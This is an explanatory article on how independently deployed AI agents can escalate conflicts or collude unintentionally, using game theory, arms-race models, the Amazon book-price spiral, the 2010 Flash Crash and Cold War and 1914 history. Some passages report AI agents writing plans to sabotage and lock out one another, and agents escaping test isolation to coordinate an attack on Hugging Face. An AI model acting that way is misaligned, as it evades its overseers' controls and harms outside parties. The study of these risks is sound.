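# Unintended escalation and coordination between independently deployed AI agents

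## What does it mean for AI agents to escalate or coordinate without anyone intending it?

AI agents are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. When they respond to one another, they can escalate, meaning that a small clash grows into a serious one. They can also coordinate, meaning that agents that should be competing settle into a pattern that benefits them and costs outsiders money. The standard example is high prices. Either outcome is unintended if the people who built and deployed the agents did not want it, and it can happen even when each agent does its own job well.

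Most of the vocabulary comes from scholars of war, who wrote about unwanted escalation, and economists, who wrote about high prices that arise without an agreement, long before AI agents existed. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, describes no entirely new failures between agents. With agents, though, the failures happen faster and on a larger scale, and people have fewer chances to step in before the damage compounds.

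### Agents and their reaction rules

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out with little or no human approval of each step. Some definitions are narrower. Gradient Institute reserves the term for software that runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The section on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers only general-purpose systems that can perceive, plan, remember and execute. Both definitions would exclude the simple pricing programs that economists have studied in much of their work. Those programs raise the same problem, so the broad definition is more useful here. An agent's principal is the person, company or other body it acts for.

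Agents are independently deployed when different parties put them to work, or when one party puts them to work on separate tasks, with no shared plan for how the agents should interact. Their tasks may be unrelated and still bring them into the same market or computer network. Gradient Institute points out that when agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation's controls reach all of them.

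What connects such agents is the reaction rule: the rule, written or learned, by which an agent turns what others did into its own next action. A seller's agent might charge one cent less than the cheapest rival. A security agent might block any address that sends more than a thousand requests a minute. If a(t) stands for what agent A does in round t, and b(t) for what agent B does, then

a(t+1) = f(b(t)) and b(t+1) = g(a(t)),

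where f is A's reaction rule and g is B's. A's designer chose f and can test it. B's designer chose g. Nobody chose the pair, and the pair determines what happens. If the agents learn, f and g also change along the way, and last month's test of f may no longer describe the agent.

Making each agent trustworthy on its own is therefore not enough to prevent escalation. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin and colleagues imagine two states with agents for cyber attack and cyber defence. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks breach defences more easily, while the defending agent learns that active defence protects a network better than passive defence. Both agents do what their owners asked, and the two states slide into a cyber conflict.

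### How a conflict grows

A conflict escalates when its intensity or scope increases in a way that at least one party considers significant. The idea comes from military strategy, and RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, contains a version of this definition. What each party considers significant matters most in practice, because one side may not notice a line that the other takes very seriously.

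The RAND study separates three mechanisms of escalation: deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. A hypothetical case with two retailers, Alder and Birch, shows the difference. Alder's agent reads the prices on Birch's website, and Birch's agent guards the site.

Escalation is deliberate when the actor knows that an act will cross a line and does it anyway. For example, Birch's managers instruct their agent to feed Alder false prices, knowing that Alder will treat this as sabotage and expecting Alder to give up.

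Escalation is inadvertent when an actor chooses an act without knowing that the other side will see it as an escalation. Before a holiday sale, Alder doubles the rate at which its agent reads Birch's pages and considers the change routine. Birch's agent treats any rate above the old one as an attack and cuts off all traffic from Alder.

Escalation is accidental when nobody with authority chose the act. For example, suppose a software fault makes Alder's agent send the same request fifty thousand times in a minute, and Birch's agent responds as it would to an attack.

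Real cases mix these kinds of escalation. If a faulty sensor reports an attack that never happened and Birch's agent strikes back, the retaliation is deliberate but its cause is accidental. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A threat of punishment may deter a deliberate step, but it cannot keep Alder from crossing a line that Alder does not know about, or prevent a software fault.

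Unintended escalation includes more than the inadvertent and accidental kinds, because deliberate escalation can also lead to an outcome nobody wanted. Suppose Alder responds to the block by sending its agent in through disguised addresses, Birch responds with false prices, and Alder then sends a flood of fake orders. Each step is deliberate and has a reason behind it, but a month later both companies are worse off than if they had let the first incident go, and neither would have chosen that result. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes the same thing in war, where single acts add up to an outcome that perhaps none of the parties wanted. One well-known way this happens is the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

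### Conflict, collusion and miscoordination

Agents can also cause harm by cooperating. In tacit collusion, rivals sustain prices or behaviour that benefit them jointly at others' expense, without any agreement or communication. Gradient Institute gives a minimal example in which one company's agent raises a price by a dollar and another company's agent does the same. Each observes that the other matched the rise instead of undercutting it, and plans to go higher. The agents exchange no messages, and their principals need not have asked for the result. Economists would call the collusion explicit if the sellers had talked to each other.

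*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) includes both unintended escalation and unintended coordination in one taxonomy. It sorts failures by how much the agents' objectives overlap and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure mode | Agents' objectives | What people want from them | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Their actions do not fit together |
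| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Cooperation | They do worse than they jointly could |
| Collusion | Usually different but overlapping | Competition | They cooperate at others' expense |

This scheme defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no agent can do better unless another does worse. Agents that fish a lake empty are in conflict even if they never interfere with each other directly. Escalation is a narrower term for a conflict that grows.

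Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but still fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues showed this with two language models, one given extra training on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of moving left. Both models aimed to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Shared rules would fix this problem but would not by themselves stop a feud or a price pattern, because in those cases at least one agent has something to gain from the harmful behaviour. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. The same improvements may make conflict and collusion worse.

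### Whose intention is missing

Escalation or coordination between AI agents is unintended if none of the people who built or deployed the agents sought it. Individual actions may still be deliberate, and the agents may have goals and plans of their own.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents back to their operators, draws a similar line for a single agent. It treats harm as unintentional if the operator did not seek it, however severe the harm is. One of its examples is a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. The operator may well have to answer for the damage, since "unintended" refers only to people's aims and does not settle who is to blame.

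This definition is harder to apply in some cases, such as when an agent reasons its way to retaliation in writing. In experiments for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), copies of one model with clashing instructions wrote out plans to sabotage one another and lock one another out. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an artificial agent's intentions as the effects it desires, including means as well as ends, but not side effects. By that standard, an agent that locks a rival out in order to finish its task intends the lockout. The people who assigned the task do not, so the outcome is still unintended in the sense above. Military usage is similar. *Dangerous Thresholds* classes it as accidental escalation when troops deliberately do something their leaders never wanted.

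The designer who foresaw the risk and deployed the agent anyway is a harder case. Courts have long dealt with defendants who insist that the harm was only a side effect. Under the concept of oblique intent, a side effect counts as intended in law if it was extremely likely to follow from the action, as *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains. Recklessness is a lower level of fault than oblique intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) defines oblique intent mathematically, so that a side effect qualifies if its probability, given the action, exceeds a threshold C between 0 and 1.

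If a court sets C at 0.9, a company whose trials ended in matching high prices 95 times in 100 obliquely intended those prices when it launched the agent. If that happened in only 5 trials in 100, the company took a risk, perhaps a reckless one, but the high prices were unintended. Where to set C is a legal judgement, not a mathematical one. But a developer who has seen the same agents produce the same result in trial after trial can hardly call the next occurrence unintended.

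In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company was trying to keep isolated from one another during test tasks found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Although the agents had one owner, they count as independently deployed because OpenAI had given them no shared plan for dealing with one another. OpenAI had not approved their cooperation, but it was not tacit, since the agents wrote to each other constantly. Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion allows for this because it includes agents whose interests already agree but whose cooperation people do not want. Tacit collusion is thus only one form of unintended coordination. Hammond and colleagues also point out that agents' decisions can line up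 through a common cause, without communication. Two copies of one model may act alike merely because they are copies, so similar behaviour alone does not prove that either reacted to the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model both conflict and collusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table below shows their payoffs, which are numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each player. A's payoff comes first.

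| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called the temptation (T = 5, for defecting against a cooperator), the reward (R = 3, for mutual cooperation), the punishment (P = 1, for mutual defection) and the "sucker's payoff" (S = 0, for cooperating with a defector).

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. In a single round, both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting.

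Repetition changes the answer. Let the same two players meet again and again, and let δ (delta) be the probability, after each round, that another follows. Each player can now adopt a reaction rule, for instance "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". If both follow it, each can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Continued cooperation is at least as good when

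3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

So if there is at least a 50% chance of another round, the prospect of future losses can sustain cooperation without a contract or any communication. This works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they know, they will defect in that round, which leaves them no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they will defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Even when the end is uncertain, permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Which pattern two agents fall into depends on their reaction rules and their past interactions, not on the payoffs alone.

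For two agents that guard rival networks, cooperating means holding back and defecting means attacking, so the harmful outcome is that both attack (1, 1). For two sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. The harmful outcome is then that both keep prices high (3, 3), which competition authorities worry about because customers pay more, a loss the table leaves out.

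### From equilibrium to dynamics

Knowing where a Nash equilibrium lies does not show whether agents will reach it. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to their three failure modes: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack), and multi-agent security. Destabilising dynamics are the feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour that can arise when systems adapt to one another. This factor is the most directly relevant to escalation and learned price coordination.

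Hammond and colleagues propose treating a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how things change over time. The pair of rules f and g is a small example. When the agents are fixed, only their actions and their environment change. When they learn, their strategies change too, and details such as the speed of learning start to matter. Such a system may settle down, cycle, jump abruptly to a new pattern after a small outside change, or become chaotic, with tiny differences at the start leading to very different results.

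A reliable learning method can become unreliable just because other learners are present. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. A single Q-learner will find the best course of action under modest conditions, but several with partly opposed interests can cycle through different behaviors without ever settling.

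In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics among the most advanced AI systems of the time, but feedback loops between much simpler programs had already caused damage. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about a trillion dollars within 15 minutes while automated trading programs reacted to one another's orders. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

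## How can two sensible rules of response produce a runaway?

One of the simplest cases of feedback between programs comes from Amazon. In spring 2011, a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Eisen reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

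Eisen watched the page for days and worked out the rules from the prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules make some sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have it and planned to buy the other copy if an order came in, counting on good customer ratings to attract one. The 27% markup would cover the purchase.

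If bordeebook's price is p at the start of a round, profnath moves to 0.9983p and bordeebook then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983p ≈ 1.2684p.

Each full round therefore raised both prices by almost 27%. From $100, the climb to the recorded peak of $23,698,655.93 takes

n = ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.376 / 0.2378 ≈ 52 rounds,

or about seven weeks at one round a day. Nobody recorded the start, but the prices that Eisen did record fit the formula well. Eight rounds from an early reading of $3,536,675.57 end within $100 of the peak. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed. Had profnath gone back to the old multiplier, the climb would have begun again.

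The figure 1.2684 is the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one full round of action and reaction. When each rule multiplies the other agent's action by a fixed number, the loop gain is the product of the two multipliers. For other rules, it is the product of their slopes, where a slope is how much one agent's action changes per unit of change in the other's. After ten rounds, a disturbance of 10 units shrinks to about 1 at a gain of 0.8 and grows to about 62 at a gain of 1.2.

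The runaway came from the combination of the two booksellers' rules. Bordeebook's rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price, and two programs like profnath's would have slowly lowered the price. But because profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% was enough to cause a runaway.

### Richardson's arms race

Nothing held the book's price back except human attention. Most conflicts have some brake, if only because fighting costs money. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, put a brake into the equations for arms races that he developed between the world wars:

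dx/dt = ky − ax + g
dy/dt = lx − by + h

x and y are two countries' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast they change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, while a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which push a country to arm even when its rival has no weapons. (These are Richardson's letters, and a, b and g are unrelated to the actions and reaction rules of the previous section.) For AI agents, x and y could be the effort two security agents put into countermeasures against each other.

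The race stands still when both speeds are zero. Solving the two equations together gives

x* = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y* = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl).

To see whether the countries return to this point after a disturbance, look for disturbances that grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt). The possible values of λ satisfy

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0,

and the larger of them is

λ = ½ [ −(a + b) + √((a − b)² + 4kl) ].

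The disturbance dies out if this λ is negative, which requires (a − b)² + 4kl < (a + b)², or more simply **ab > kl**, meaning that restraint has to outweigh reaction. Loop gain leads to the same condition. If x rises by one unit and stays there, y eventually settles l/b higher, and a rise of that size in y lifts x by a further (k/a)(l/b). This loop gain, kl/ab, is below 1 exactly when ab is greater than kl.

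When a = b = g = h = 1 and both countries start from zero, setting k = l = 0.8 makes each country's armament level settle at (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.64) = 5. With k = l = 1.2, the formula gives −5, which is impossible for an armament level, and both levels grow without limit.

| Time | Armament of each country, k = l = 0.8 | Armament of each country, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 32 |
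| 20 | 4.9 | 268 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 2,012 |

Grievances affect the level at which a stable race settles, but not whether it is stable. A stable race can still be ruinous, because that level rises steeply near the threshold, from 10 at k = l = 0.9 to 50 at k = l = 0.98. Stability depends only on the product kl, so a party that responds weakly can stabilize a race with one that responds strongly. With k = 1.2 and l = 0.5, the two levels settle at 5.5 and 3.75.

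Adding a third agent can make a stable pair unstable. Suppose three agents each react with strength 0.6 to each of the other two, and every restraint and grievance again equals 1. Any two of them alone would settle at 2.5. With all three together, each agent faces a combined push of 1.2 against a restraint of 1, so all three escalate without limit, a problem that testing them in pairs would not have revealed.

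### What delay adds

Richardson's equations assume that each side sees the other's current level. Real agents often act on slightly outdated information, so an action meant to correct a deviation can cause a new one.

Suppose one shop charges $20 for an item and another charges $10, and each shop's agent closes half the gap every round because the owners want to match each other. With current information, both prices reach $15 after one round and stay there. With information one round old, both prices also reach $15, but the agents then respond to the earlier gap of $10, so the first shop's price drops to $10 and the second's rises to $20. The prices continue to swap every three rounds indefinitely. If each agent closes 60% of the gap instead, the prices still converge quickly with current information, but with information one round old the swings grow by about 10% a round on average.

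The length of a round also determines whether anyone has time to step in. At one round a second, the two booksellers' rules would have taken the price from $100 to $23.7 million in under a minute.

### A feud from a single mistake

A feud can also start when neither agent has a grievance or reacts too strongly. Tit-for-tat is a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Two players who follow it get 3 points each in every round, as long as neither makes a mistake.

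If a glitch makes A defect once, B copies the defection in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles, so each alternates between getting 5 and 0, an average of 2.5. Because each copies the other exactly, the loop gain is 1, and the disturbance neither grows nor fades. It takes another mistake to break the pattern, and that mistake may lead to mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation.

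Let every move come out wrong with a small probability ε (epsilon). A's move in this round is a copy of B's last move, which was itself a copy of A's move before that, and so on back to the start. After n rounds, the probability that the latest copy still shows cooperation is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

However small ε is, the second term shrinks toward zero, and each player ends up cooperating half the time. The two moves in any round come from separate chains of copies, so they are independent. Each of the four outcomes therefore occurs in a quarter of the rounds in the long run, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

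Lowering the error rate only delays this. At an error rate of 1%, the advantage of having started peacefully halves about every 34 rounds, and at 0.1% it halves about every 346. Two programs can play that many rounds in minutes. Variants that sometimes forgive a defection do better.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, many automated trading rules interacted at once. Most of the evidence concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined the E-mini's trading records account by account in *The Flash Crash*. The two studies are not fully independent, because the regulators' staff drew on an early version of the economists' work.

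At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when markets were already turbulent, the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule created a feedback loop, because the program sold more when others traded more, and its sales gave them more to trade.

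Much of the volume that afternoon came from fast trading programs that bought contracts and resold them to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. High volume normally suggests plenty of buyers, but in 14 seconds near the bottom these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, and added only about 200 to their combined holdings. If, to take a made-up figure, each contract the fund sold had changed hands ten more times within the minute, it would have added 11 contracts to volume. The fund's program would then have sold 0.09 × 11 = 0.99 more, for a loop gain of almost 1.

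The fast programs could not absorb the sales. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, whose combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts. Shortly before the bottom, these accounts sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. With so few buy orders left, each further sale could move the price much more than it would have that morning.

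At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when a chain of pending orders would move the price more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then reopened the market. Prices steadied at once and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Individual shares had no such pause, and some fell furthest after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 a minute later, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate study with the same main title. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

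The fast programs did not need to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it and found that the relationship between these programs' holdings and prices did not change significantly as prices fell. In their 2014 draft, they argued that the programs still made the crash worse, because the programs tend to take the last contracts on offer at a given price just before the price moves. This speeds up the move by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but can add to the fall when the market is already falling. They draw no causal conclusion from the pattern in the published version.

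### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, replied to the regulators that the fund had made less than 5% of E-mini sales in the three and a half minutes when the price fell fastest. That makes it less likely that the fund pushed the price down by itself. The fund's program could still have contributed, because it had by then sold about 35,000 contracts into a market whose usual middlemen would hold only a few thousand.

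In 2015 US authorities named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending them to go through, in order to mislead other traders. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to charges that he had contributed to the crash, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In January 2020 a judge spared him prison and ordered a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

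Sarao's guilty plea does not show how much his orders moved the market. Aldrich and colleagues tested the orders' effect using the full record of E-mini orders, including those that never led to a trade. Sarao's orders were well away from the current price, where imbalances between buy and sell orders had almost no relationship with later price movements. They concluded that the spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the large sell order in an unsettled market was enough to explain it. But they could not rule out that some programs reacted specifically to such distant orders, because the programs' rules are secret.

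In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen point instead to the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one, which keeps prices together and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in the others. They offer "suggestive evidence" that this activity broke down before prices collapsed. They estimate that the breakdown cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which would make the fund a victim of the crash as well as its possible trigger. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood.

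Even the five-second pause may not fully explain the recovery. The regulators and Kirilenko and colleagues gave it much of the credit because the recovery followed it so closely. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. At nearly the same time as the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the data feed began to label the reports as late. The recovery started right afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they did not trust the data, and come back when they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary but not enough on its own.

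The large order in a thin market is the best-supported explanation of how the crash began. The responses of other traders and programs turned that order into a crash, but it is much less clear which responses mattered most.

### What the models leave out

The reaction rules stay fixed in all of these models, but the loop gain of a real market changes with the number of buyers left. Budgets or physical limits eventually end every real spiral. Richardson's equations also have a mixed record in forecasting military spending.

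The most important omission is foresight. Richardson knew this, and wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". An agent that recognises the pattern can change its rule. In the tit-for-tat feud, suppose A sees that its next retaliation will only bring another one, and cooperates instead. Both agents then return to cooperating. A gets 3 points instead of 5 in that round, but 3 instead of 0 in the next, so it is ahead after two rounds.

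Foresight can also make a runaway worse. Once Eisen and friends could predict the booksellers' prices to five digits, they began thinking about how to exploit the two programs. In a falling market, a trader who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first, and an agent that expects an attack may likewise see an advantage in acting early.

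## How do opponents who want peace end up at war, and has it ever happened by accident?

No major war clearly began without some leader choosing to fight. But leaders who would have preferred peace have chosen war because they feared something worse, and scholars of the Cold War identified several ways this can happen. Nuclear forces have also produced false alarms that people caught in time. Some scholars conclude that machines could start a war nobody chose.

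### The fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could drive two rational opponents to war even though both prefer peace. The book version (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might, or because the other might fear that he will.

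Here is the problem with made-up payoffs for two countries, A's first:

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| A strikes | 2, −5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is worth 3 and a successful surprise attack only 2, so unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a country does worse by attacking a peaceful opponent. Yet both countries holding back and both striking are Nash equilibria, because a country that is sure what the other will do should do the same.

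Usually A isn't sure. If p is the probability that B will strike, A can expect

3(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p from holding back, and
2(1 − p) + 0p = 2 − 2p from striking.

Striking is better for A when 2 − 2p > 3 − 8p, which simplifies to **p > 1/6**. The threshold is low because A loses only one point by attacking a peaceful B, but five by failing to attack a B that strikes.

B has the same payoffs, and A knows it. So A must consider whether B wants war and also whether B sees more than a one-in-six chance that A will attack. If A sees only a 10% chance that B wants war, that alone does not justify an attack. But if A also sees a 10% chance that a peaceful B will strike out of fear, the total chance of attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and A should strike first. B can reason the same way about A, and then each side's fear of the other is justified.

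Schelling was not satisfied with adding up suspicions this way, because each further layer ("he thinks that I think that he thinks") is a separate guess and nothing in the situation determines its size. He therefore built a model in which both sides know exactly how likely the other is to attack without good reason, whether from madness, a misjudgement or a technical fault. In that model, fear does not build up gradually. If the chance is 10% on each side, both know that neither has reason to strike, and the risk stays where it was. If B's chance is 20%, A will strike, B knows this, and so B strikes as well. War is then certain, although neither side wanted it and A may have been perfectly reliable.

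Fear can grow step by step only if a player becomes more likely to shoot as the danger rises. Nervous people behave like this. A calm government with a warning system can too, because the system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and making it more sensitive reduces the first error but increases the second. A government that grows more worried will therefore act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. That gives the other government a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

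A simplified version shows how quickly this can add up. Let each side's chance of a mistaken attack in a crisis be 5% plus a fraction s of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at

q = 0.05 / (1 − s).

At s = 0.5, q is 10%, and at s = 0.7 it reaches one in six. Above s = 0.7, a deliberate first strike also becomes advantageous. The loop gain here is s², and Schelling's full model, like Richardson's arms race, is stable only if the loop gain is below 1. Both governments would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them is hard to enforce because an inspector can count radars but can't see how long officers will wait before they believe what the radars show.

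### The security dilemma and the spiral

Schelling assumed that surprise gives an advantage, and the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when it does. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates the dilemma with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. The Germans understood this better than the British did.

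The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is cheaper, a state can offset a rival's new weapons by buying fewer than the rival did, which keeps the loop gain of an arms race below 1. If attack is cheaper, the gain tends to be above 1. Striking first also becomes more attractive, which makes a crisis more dangerous.

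A's vulnerability also affects the threshold for striking first. If A's payoff from being struck is −1 instead of −5, the threshold rises from one in six to one in two. Jervis points out that a state that can survive the first blow has time to find out whether a threat is real, and so it alarms its neighbours less. Good backups could do the same for an agent that guards a computer network.

The spiral model describes how the security dilemma changes each side's beliefs. Each side sees the other's precautions as hostile and responds with threats, which give the other evidence that it was right to worry. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) contrasts this with the deterrence model, in which war comes because an aggressor doubts that others will fight. The two models imply opposite policies, since a concession may calm a frightened opponent but encourage a greedy one, and governments often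 can't tell which they are facing.

Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders expect their own peaceful intentions to be obvious. In 1950, as US troops in Korea approached the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene in self-defence, because he assumed the Chinese understood that the Americans were no threat to them. China did intervene, and American leaders concluded that it had been hostile all along.

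A growing exchange of threats before a war does not prove that a spiral caused it. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Misunderstandings were common, but in Jervis's view the threats mostly revealed an existing conflict. Japan wanted to dominate China and the United States was prepared to fight to prevent it, so better information would not have reconciled their aims.

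### Escalation as a side effect of ordinary fighting

Barry Posen, another political scientist, studied how a war could escalate after it had begun. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982) focuses on northern Europe, where the Soviet Union kept many of its submarines with nuclear missiles. In a non-nuclear war, NATO might have sent its own submarines there to keep Soviet vessels away from Atlantic shipping. They would have found it hard to sink ordinary submarines without also threatening the ones carrying nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could then have feared that they were losing their ability to retaliate, and felt pressure to use the missiles while they still had them.

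Escalation can happen without a sensor failing or an officer disobeying. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, describes nuclear escalation as a natural accompaniment of conventional fighting, distinct from both accident and a preference for nuclear war. A cyber agent could create the same risk. If it is told to disable an enemy's air defence network, and the enemy also uses that network to watch for nuclear attack, the agent can frighten a nuclear power while doing its job correctly.

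The fear of inadvertent escalation can also keep states from fighting. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear strategy, treats it as a restraint on war between nuclear powers. A leader who suspects that a small war could get out of hand has a reason not to start one. Leaders can also exploit this fear through brinkmanship, which Schelling defined as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control, so that the other side gives way to end the danger. In both cases the restraint comes from decision-makers who understand the risk, and an agent that scores only the success of its own operation would lack it.

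### July 1914: chain reaction or choice?

The First World War is the standard example of a war that got out of control. On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Two days later Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation, calling up its reserves and beginning to move its whole army into position. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and invaded Belgium, which brought in Britain.

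The case for a chain reaction rests on the military plans. Germany planned to go through Belgium and defeat France before Russia was ready to fight. German mobilisation therefore led almost directly to an invasion, and every day that Russia prepared left Germany less time to carry out its plan. Both sides also believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Jervis contrasts the armies, which rushed to attack when war came, with the navies, which prepared to defend themselves. Nobody thought that moving first gave navies such an advantage, because mines, submarines and coastal guns protected ships in port.

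The historian Geoffrey Blainey rejected the idea of accidental war. He argued in *The Causes of War* that a war's length, its cost and the defeat are often unintended, but the decision to fight is not. Wars tend to start when two sides disagree about which is stronger, and each therefore expects to gain more by fighting than by settling. The historian Patrice Higonnet had written that nobody wanted the Seven Years' War, which spiraled out of minor clashes between Britain and France in North America. According to Jervis, Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the beginning, and that the first clashes were small only because each side underestimated the other and hoped to win with little effort.

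Michael Howard, a British military historian, knew of no war that had started by accident. Leaders have often been surprised by the war they got, but Howard did not count that as starting one by mistake. In *The Great War*, published in The National Interest, he saw nothing mysterious about the outbreak of war in 1914 and blamed a series of bad judgements, including Germany's support for the Austrian ultimatum to Serbia and Russia's early order for general mobilisation. Howard wrote in an essay on HistoryNet that Europeans were surprised by the occasion for the war, "but not by the fact of it". They had come through several similar crises in the previous five years.

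Marc Trachtenberg made the most detailed case, by following the decisions day by day. On 29 July Germany's ambassador warned the Russian foreign minister that further mobilisation would make Germany mobilise too, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. That evening the tsar withdrew an order for general mobilisation after a telegram from the German emperor. The next day, under pressure from ministers and generals, he approved it again. Russia's leaders knew the order's likely consequences and had shown that they could stop it. In Trachtenberg's view, political leaders still controlled the decision despite the military plans.

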